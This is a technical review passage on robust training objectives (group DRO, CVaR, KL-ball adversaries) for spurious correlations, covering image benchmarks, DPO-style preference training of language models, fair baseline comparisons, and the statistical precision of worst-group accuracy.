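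Some failures do come from the features a network has learned. Kirichenko and colleagues placed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit matched the label in every training image, a new last layer could not identify the vehicle with high accuracy. They also retrained the last layer of a ResNet50 on pictures with altered textures, which raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those pictures gave a share of 81.4%.

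### What stronger pretraining adds

Izmailov and colleagues also trained 78 networks on each of Waterbirds and CelebA, varying the architecture and pretraining. Networks with higher average accuracy on data like the training data tended to have higher worst-group accuracy after DFR. ConvNeXt Large, a 2022 image network pretrained on a much larger collection than the usual ResNet50, did best, with worst-group accuracy of 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA.

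Networks with better pretraining still needed a better last layer. With ERM alone, ConvNeXt Large scored 88.9% on Waterbirds, but no network scored above 51% on CelebA.

The difference may come from the pretraining data, since the larger collection has many of the Waterbirds species among its classes. One ConvNeXt scored 94.3% after training on Waterbirds and 94.0% without that training, using a new last layer. Even the usual ResNet50 reached 88.2% this way. A high score on Waterbirds can therefore reflect good pretraining more than a good objective, and a method's lead with an older network may disappear with a newer one. These networks all date from 2022 or earlier, so the exact figures may not apply to later ones.

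### Preference data as labelled examples

The language models discussed so far were mostly classifiers, such as BERT on the FDCL18 tweets. Models that write text usually go through preference training. A person or a scoring model picks the better of two responses to a prompt, and training on many such comparisons makes the preferred kind of response more likely. This is done either by reinforcement learning against a reward model fitted to the comparisons or by training the language model on them directly.

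Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a 2023 method, takes the direct route. If π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, and y_w and y_l are the preferred and rejected responses to prompt x, the loss on a comparison is

$$\ell = \log(1 + e^{-u}), \qquad u = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]$$

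This is the logistic loss from earlier, with u as the margin, so CVaR, group DRO and the KL ball can all use comparisons as their examples. The two models are identical at the start, so every comparison begins with a loss of log 2.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) applied group DRO to such losses in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*. Their algorithm updates the group weights much like Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm, and also adds the group's name to the prompt. In the main test, the groups were survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions each. The preferred response was a country's most common answer, and the rejected one was another answer chosen at random.

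Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, using a squared loss instead of the logistic one. Over five seeds, training with group DRO lowered the loss on the worst country, and the model ranked more of that country's answer pairs correctly. They tested a shift in the mix of countries, all of which appeared in training. They acknowledge that their method has no significant advantage when the groups are balanced and about equally hard. In simulations where the groups differed only in size, weighting each group by the inverse of its size achieved much of the gain.

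### A KL ball is not the usual KL penalty

Preference training normally includes a KL divergence already. With r as the reward, the standard reinforcement-learning objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ r(x, y) \right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

This penalty discourages the learner from moving its responses away from those of the starting model, whereas a KL ball limits how far the adversary can reweight the original data set. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point, while a larger radius κ trains it for a bigger change in the data. The two are easy to confuse because both lead to exponential weights, proportional to exp(r/β) for responses under the penalty and to exp(ℓ/τ) for examples under the adversary.

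*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) introduced KLDPO, which keeps β inside the DPO loss and also weights the comparisons by exp((ℓᵢ − ℓ̄)/τ), where ℓ̄ is the average loss. Subtracting the average has no effect once the weights are normalized to sum to 1, so these are the KL adversary's usual weights at a fixed τ. At τ = 0.005, one of the values used in the paper, even small differences in loss produce large differences in weight, as they do at the low temperatures in P-DRO.

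Such an adversary could work poorly on human preferences, which vary even when annotators make no mistakes. Under the preference model that DPO assumes, a response whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred only 73% of the time, so 27% of labels favor the other response. By the earlier calculation for noisy labels, CVaR at α = 0.5 would do best by giving both responses the same reward, which in DPO means leaving the model unchanged.

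Xu and colleagues tested models on preferences that rewarded different qualities from those rewarded in training. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2 on preferences for text that expressed mostly fear and then shifted the evaluation towards anger. DPO got much worse as the shift grew, while KLDPO stayed stable. In another, they trained a Llama model with one billion parameters on mixtures of two quality scores and evaluated it on five scores, three of which were not used in training. KLDPO did better than DPO on all five.

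They also measured the general abilities of models trained on a single overall score. With eight billion parameters and τ = 0.01, KLDPO scored higher than DPO on following instructions (0.75 against 0.62) and mathematics (0.22 against 0.03), but lower on multistep reasoning (0.36 against 0.44). DPO's mathematics score was below the 0.08 it reached with three billion parameters, which suggests that DPO had damaged the larger model. KLDPO may have done better simply because it changed the model less. Scores from before preference training would help to test this explanation, but the main results table doesn't include them.

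*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes an earlier method, Dr. DPO, as also training against the worst case in a KL ball around the comparisons. Xu and colleagues say Dr. DPO was meant for corrupted preference data. But an exact KL adversary would give mislabelled comparisons more weight, so any tolerance for them would have to come from something else, such as the approximation Dr. DPO uses in training.

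The paper's own method changes the labels instead. If q is the probability that the first response in a pair is better, the adversary can move q by up to √(ρq(1−q)), where ρ sets the adversary's strength. At ρ = 0.1, a probability of 0.5 can move by 0.16 and one of 0.99 by at most 0.03. Close comparisons can therefore change most, and the adversary can represent disagreement missing from the recorded labels.

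### CVaR over a model's own outputs

In reinforcement learning, the examples are texts that the model writes during training, and a low reward takes the place of a high loss. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) applied CVaR by updating the model only on the lowest-reward outputs in each batch. They started with whole batches so that the model also learned from successes, then gradually reduced the fraction of each batch they used until it reached α.

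The models had to continue film reviews positively and continue online comments without toxicity. These are the average scores of GPT-2's continuations for the most negative or toxic prompts, over three seeds, where higher is better:

| Task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −1.16 ± 0.37 | −0.44 ± 0.51 |
| Jigsaw comments | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.06 ± 0.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 2.56 ± 0.08 | 2.83 ± 0.05 |

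The gain on film reviews is about two standard errors, but the other two gains are at least five. On the reviews, perplexity rose from 44.3 to 47.4, so the model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary positive text. A single run with the six-billion-parameter GPT-J gave similar results. The experiments tested a shift towards harder prompts of the same kind.

An automatic classifier scores the worst case here, so a better score may not mean better text. In one published sample, the prompt calls a film awful and its plot stupid, the CVaR model continues by calling the acting fantastic, and the classifier gave the continuation a positive score. Chaudhary and colleagues did check for the crudest shortcut, repeating words such as "great", and found that the model had not used it.

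### Group DRO with changing groups

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen3 models to solve mathematics problems. It groups problems into bins by recent success rate, where success means at least one correct answer in eight attempts. Problems change bins as the model improves. One method, Prompt-GDRO, changes the weight of each bin. Another, Rollout-GDRO, changes how many answers the model writes for each problem in a bin, while keeping the overall average at four.

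These are the percentages of test problems with at least one correct answer in eight:

| Model size | Baseline | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

The gains are 5 to 7 points, which the paper reports as relative improvements of 9% to 13%. These figures are averages over benchmarks, not worst-group results. They come from the best checkpoint of each run and are reported without standard deviations. In a smaller study on a set of mathematics problems, worst-group accuracy rose from 33.9% to 39.6%.

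These groups have little in common with those in Waterbirds. The method bins problems by how often the model solves them, not by their content, so it is closer to a loss-only objective. Problems on which a shortcut fails could share a bin with problems that are merely difficult or have a wrong answer key.

It is also unclear whether Prompt-GDRO targets the worst bin. The baseline algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem, so the differences sum to zero. Just after the model writes its answers, the paper's average loss for a problem therefore equals the KL penalty, however often the model fails. By the paper's definition, the bins that gained the most weight had success rates of 60% to 90%, but one caption describes bin 0 as the solved problems, which would reverse the order. The gains may come from training more on problems that the model sometimes solves,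 which could help without any worst-case guarantee.

### Would these methods stop a model from preferring long answers?

None of these language-model tests includes a known spurious correlation, such as a link between an answer's length and the annotators' preference, so they do not show whether worst-case training would stop a language model from relying on one.

Suppose that annotators prefer the longer answer in 90% of comparisons, but only because longer answers tend to be more complete. A model that judges by length alone is wrong on the other 10%. If these percentages are the same in every country, group DRO over countries has no difference between groups to correct. Topic DRO had the same weakness on BiasedSST. Group DRO would need to separate comparisons the longer answer won from those the shorter answer won. CVaR or a KL ball could upweight the 10% because their losses are high,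 but would also upweight comparisons with ordinary disagreement between annotators.

Using CVaR at the reinforcement-learning stage won't correct a preference for length that the reward model has already learned. Long answers would receive high rewards and stay out of the worst fraction, while good short answers could fall into it, and training would push the model to lengthen them. Chaudhary and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged, and so does *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), which builds on their objective.

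## What can an experiment with each baseline establish?

Experiments that compare two training methods often vary more than the objective. One method may get group labels, more hyperparameter tuning or a different rule for choosing its final model. Any of these differences can produce a lead in worst-group accuracy, so what a lead establishes depends on the baseline and on what the experimenters kept equal.

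### Beating ERM

A lead over ERM means little if the experimenters chose the ERM model by average accuracy, because that favours models that rely on the spurious feature. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, instead chose the final models with group-labelled validation, after trying 50 random combinations of settings for each method and running each combination five times. ERM then scored 79.7% on CelebA's worst group, compared with 40.3% in the 2022 comparison and 47.2% in *Just Train Twice*.

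The selection rule can't explain all of this, because Liu and colleagues also chose their ERM model with group labels. The wider search probably helped too. The best ERM setting for CelebA used batches of 128 and an ℓ2 penalty 1,000 times the weakest one tried.

RP-DRO's 15-point lead over ERM on CelebA in 2022 is much smaller than the 39-point difference between two papers' ERM scores. This doesn't show that tuned ERM is better, because RP-DRO was selected without group labels. But selecting two methods differently can reverse their ranking. When Idrissi and colleagues selected both methods with group labels, ERM averaged 73.5% and group DRO 80.5% across four data sets. Selecting group DRO by average accuracy lowered its score to 65.6%, below the 73.5% for ERM selected with group labels.

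When a baseline does clearly worse than ERM, the selection rule may also be the cause. CVaR at α = 1 and the KL ball at radius zero are identical to ERM, so a search that includes values near these should produce at least one model about as good as ERM's. *Change is Hard* searched values of α up to 1, yet CVaR without group labels scored 18 points below ERM on MultiNLI. Either the 16 random settings did not include the useful values, or better models were trained but not selected.

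### Beating CVaR or the KL ball

If a parametric adversary beats CVaR or the KL ball, this is probably because its weights depend on the content of the examples. That conclusion is justified only if the baseline had an equally careful search over α or κ, the same batch size and the same selection rule.

In 2022, Michel and colleagues tried the same number of values for τ in RP-DRO and κ in the KL ball, but the largest κ placed no limit on the adversary in a minibatch. They also used error rates instead of losses in the Minmax selection rule, because error rates had worked better in preliminary experiments on BiasedSST. The comparison also included BiasedSST, so this choice may have favoured the method they were developing.

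A cleaner test would use the same τ for both adversaries. A loss-only adversary with weights proportional to exp(ℓ/τ), trained with the same batches, would differ from RP-DRO only in how it computes the weights. Experimenters could also shuffle RP-DRO's weights among examples with similar losses. If the classifier did equally well with the shuffled weights, the gain would not be due to the content of the examples.

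Even a well-controlled improvement over a baseline wouldn't show that the adversary had concentrated weight on the minority group. To show that, experimenters must measure how much weight each group receives during training.

### Separating balance from the worst case

Group DRO both gives small groups more weight than ERM does and adapts the weights to the current losses. Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm samples every group equally often and starts with equal group weights, so it begins as ordinary training on balanced groups. With the step size ν set to zero, it would continue that way throughout. Comparing group DRO only with ERM therefore can't show whether the adaptation helped.

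Idrissi and colleagues tested balance without an adversary. They either reweighted the data, by drawing examples from small classes or groups more often, or subsampled it, by discarding examples until all classes or groups were equal in size. These are the worst-group test accuracies in per cent, with standard deviations over five runs:

| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
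|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 61.3 ± 2.0 | 73.5 |
| JTT | No | 75.6 ± 7.7 | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 67.5 ± 1.9 | 67.8 ± 1.6 | 74.1 |
| Reweighted classes | No | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 68.0 ± 1.9 | 67.5 ± 0.6 | 76.2 |
| Subsampled classes | No | 79.9 ± 3.3 | 82.4 ± 1.7 | 64.9 ± 1.4 | 51.2 ± 3.0 | 69.6 |
| Reweighted groups | Yes | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 72.0 ± 1.9 | 78.4 |
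| Subsampled groups | Yes | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 71.8 ± 1.4 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 1.2 | 80.5 |

Group DRO's higher mean comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three data sets, group DRO and reweighted groups both average 81.3%, and subsampled groups average 82.2%. The paper found no significant difference between the three methods on any of those data sets. Subsampling used only 224 Waterbirds images, and an epoch took about 5 minutes, compared with 39 for group DRO.

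On MultiNLI, group DRO's 8.4-point lead over the next-best method is about 15 standard errors. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that balancing is too drastic on this dataset. About 7% of the sentence pairs contain one of the negation words, but balancing the six groups gives those pairs half the weight. Subsampling keeps 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs. Group DRO can reduce a group's share of the weight once another group has a higher loss. No experiment tested this explanation separately, but the result suggests that adaptive weights can help beyond balancing.

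Class balancing is the corresponding control for methods without group labels. On CelebA, reweighting the classes scored 7 points higher than JTT, but JTT's results varied so much that the difference is only about two standard errors. If CVaR beats ERM but not class balancing on such data, it may only have corrected for the rare label.

Balancing the classes doesn't remove the spurious correlation. In Waterbirds, about 95% of each kind of bird would still appear against the matching background. In CelebA, balancing the classes raises the share of blonds among men from 2% to about 11%, whereas balancing the groups raises it to 50%.

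The best form of balancing depends on regularisation. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only the weakest ℓ2 penalty and no early stopping, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 12.0 points for reweighted groups and 10.3 for group DRO, but only 1.5 for subsampled groups. This agrees with the earlier finding that weights matter less when a model fits all its training data. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) shows theoretically that subsampling lowers the worst-group error of maximum-margin classifiers when the data have heavy tails.

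A method that beats a baseline on one data set may also fail to beat it on another. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark can perform poorly on another. They advise practitioners to choose a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to their own problem.

### Group DRO as a reference

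Michel and colleagues call group DRO "Oracle DRO" and treat its score as an upper bound on worst-group accuracy for other methods. No model of the same type can have a lower worst-group loss on the training data than an exact group DRO solution. Another method can still have higher worst-group accuracy on test data, because group DRO can memorise a small group, and a method with a more suitable penalty, better features or additional images can generalise better.

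Group DRO's score also depends on how well the experimenters tune it. Its published results on Waterbirds range from 78.6% in *Change is Hard* to 91.4% in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. Group DRO is supposed to be the upper bound, but reweighted groups, at 87.6%, would be 9 points above the first result and 4 points below the second.

If a method matches well-tuned group DRO without using group labels in training, the named groups can be protected without those labels in training. The method may still need group labels for validation. The result does not extend to unnamed groups or to changes within a group.

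A difference within the noise is also weak evidence that two methods perform equally well. On FDCL18, RP-DRO scored 1.7 points below group DRO, with a standard error of about 1.9 over five runs each. An approximate 95% interval for the difference extends from group DRO being 3 points worse to 7 points better. To claim that two methods match, experimenters should decide beforehand how large a gap would matter, then do enough runs to rule out a gap of that size.

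If a method loses to group DRO, the gap may come partly from training labels and partly from validation labels. In 2022, only group DRO had both, and it beat ERM on CelebA by 49 points. When Idrissi and colleagues tuned group DRO and ERM with the same validation labels, the gap was 7 points.

### Group DRO with eight minority images

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested group DRO with far fewer minority examples than the usual benchmarks provide. In most of its data sets, each minority group had eight of the 800 training images and two of the 200 validation images. The symmetric versions had a minority group in each class, and the asymmetric versions had one in only one class.

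The images and spurious features were:

- Squares, in which the label is the brightness of a small square and the spurious feature is the brightness of the background.
- Smiling, which uses CelebA faces with a watermark whose opacity predicts the label.
- Blond, which uses the familiar CelebA hair-colour task.
- Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which each hospital's colour cast predicts cancer.
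- Follicles, a set of ovarian follicle images in which size predicts the stage of development. Its smallest group had 93 training images.

They first trained a ResNet18 with ERM and then tried to correct it. Besides group DRO and DFR, the methods included RR-ClArC, which penalises the network's sensitivity to the spurious feature, and CFKD, which adds artificially altered images to the training data. These are the worst-group accuracies in per cent, with true group labels for the methods that need them:

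| Data set | ERM, training | ERM, test | DFR, test | Group DRO, test | RR-ClArC, test | CFKD, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 100.0 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 53.6 | 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 100.0 | 12.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 | 81.0 | 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 12.5 | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 32.6 | 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 100.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 42.7 | 65.4 | 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 100.0 | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 55.8 | 52.1 |
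| Blond, asymmetric | 100.0 | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.0 | 66.1 | 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 100.0 | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 68.7 | 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 100.0 | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 | 54.9 | 36.2 |
| Follicles | 49.4 | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Group DRO improved on ERM in eight of the nine cases and raised the mean from 22% to 48%. Its two gains on Blond were only two and four photographs out of 165. RR-ClArC uses the same group labels but scored higher than group DRO in seven cases, which is further evidence against treating group DRO as an upper bound.

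The ranking is much less certain. Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to networks that ERM had already trained. Most of these networks fitted every training image, which left little loss for group DRO to reduce. Delzer and Bender do not report the variation between repeated runs. CFKD also used an "oracle" network trained on unbiased data, and Bender helped develop CFKD.

Model selection was also unreliable. With two validation images, a group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a model that is right half the time will get both images right in a quarter of cases. On symmetric Smiling, Delzer and Bender replaced the true group labels with ones inferred by clustering, which were only 20% accurate for one minority group, yet group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 4.8% to 40.8%. Worse labels would hardly cause such an improvement, so chance in model selection is a more likely explanation.

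### How precise is a worst-group score?

If a model is right with probability p on examples from a group, its measured accuracy on n independent test examples has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For CelebA's 180 blond men and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 43% to 57%. Training with more seeds doesn't reduce this error, and variation between seeds adds to it. RP-DRO's standard deviation of 9.2 points over five runs adds a standard error of 4.1 points, for a combined error of up to 5.5 points.

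Comparing two models on the same photographs can be more precise, because they often get the same ones right or wrong. Suppose one model gets 90 right and another gets 100, a lead of 5.6 points. If exactly one model is right on 20 of the photographs, the standard error of the lead is about 2.4 points. If that number is 80, the standard error is about 5.0 points. The two accuracies don't reveal this number, so a paper would need to publish it.

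*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that the formula can understate the uncertainty for small groups with accuracies near 0% or 100%. If a model gets none of 23 reviews right, for example, the estimated standard error is zero, but the Wilson interval still runs from 0% to 14%. Both *meval* (2025), a toolbox for measuring performance on subgroups, and *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) use Wilson intervals for accuracy.

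*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) used simulations to test standard 95% confidence intervals for a measure of how well models rank cases, rather than for accuracy. The intervals contained the true value 91.4% of the time with 10 examples and 95.6% of the time with 200.

The lowest measured accuracy across several groups tends to underestimate the true worst-group accuracy. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% in each of four groups, and each group has 180 test examples. The lowest measured accuracy will average about 46%, because at least one group will usually score below 50% by chance. With 16 such groups, it will average about 43%.

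This bias almost disappears when one group is far worse than the rest, as is common with ERM. Robust training tends to make the groups' accuracies more equal, so the bias may make its measured gain too small. Averaging worst-group accuracy over seeds doesn't correct the bias. Publishing every group's accuracy would let readers see whether the same group is worst in each run.

Checking many groups also makes it more likely that one of them will differ by chance. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* therefore uses a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 16 comparisons, a threshold of 0.05 becomes about 0.003.

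### Why a low training loss is no certificate

Seven of Delzer and Bender's nine ERM networks had 100% worst-group accuracy on training data, but between 1.0% and 42.1% on test data. Their worst-case training losses would also have been low if the networks were confident in their correct answers.

The DRO guarantee doesn't cover new photographs, because all three objectives only reweight the training examples. Any distribution that includes a new photograph has infinite KL divergence from the training sample, so no finite radius κ would be large enough to include it.

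Statistics can connect the sample to new data, but the guarantee is weak for a small group and a flexible model. If a model chosen in advance got all eight examples from a group right, its true accuracy would be at least 69% with 95% confidence. Training, however, chose the model using those eight examples, so a guarantee must cover every model it could have chosen. With M possible models and n_g independent training examples from the group, a standard bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

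$$\text{true error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(M/\delta)}{2n_g}}$$

A network with one million 32-bit parameters has up to 2^(32,000,000) possible versions. For the 56 waterbirds on land, the bound's second term is then about 445, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. Sharper bounds exist, but minimising a worst-case loss doesn't provide one. Sagawa and colleagues' adjustment, C/√n_g, depends on group size in the same way, but C is chosen by tuning, so the adjustment doesn't guarantee a limit on the error.

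A test on new examples avoids this problem if the experimenters finalize the model before the test. The binomial intervals above then apply to each named group, provided that the group's examples in deployment resemble those in the test.

### What each comparison supports

The table assumes that both methods are tuned with equal effort and use the same validation labels. It covers cases where the tested method matches group DRO without using group labels in training, or outperforms one of the other baselines.

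| Baseline | Information used in training | Claim a fair comparison supports | Claim it does not support | Control needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Inputs and labels | The new method helps the worst group on this data set | The worst-case objective caused the gain | Balanced classes or groups |
| Balanced classes | Inputs and labels | The method does more than correct unequal class sizes | The method found the minority group | Measured weight on each group |
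| Balanced groups | Inputs, labels and groups | The method adds something to equal group weights | The same gain will appear on other data | Both reweighting and subsampling, with tuned regularisation |
| CVaR | Inputs and labels, with weights set by losses | The method beats equal weights on the highest losses | The method beats every loss-only objective | A full search over α, with equal batch sizes |
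| KL ball | Inputs and labels, with weights set by losses | Weights based on content add something to weights based on losses | The adversary found the minority group | The same τ and batch size, and measured weight on each group |
| Group DRO | Inputs, labels and groups | Named groups can be protected without group labels in training | The method protects unnamed groups or handles changes within groups | Well-tuned group DRO, an interval for the difference and tests on other shifts |
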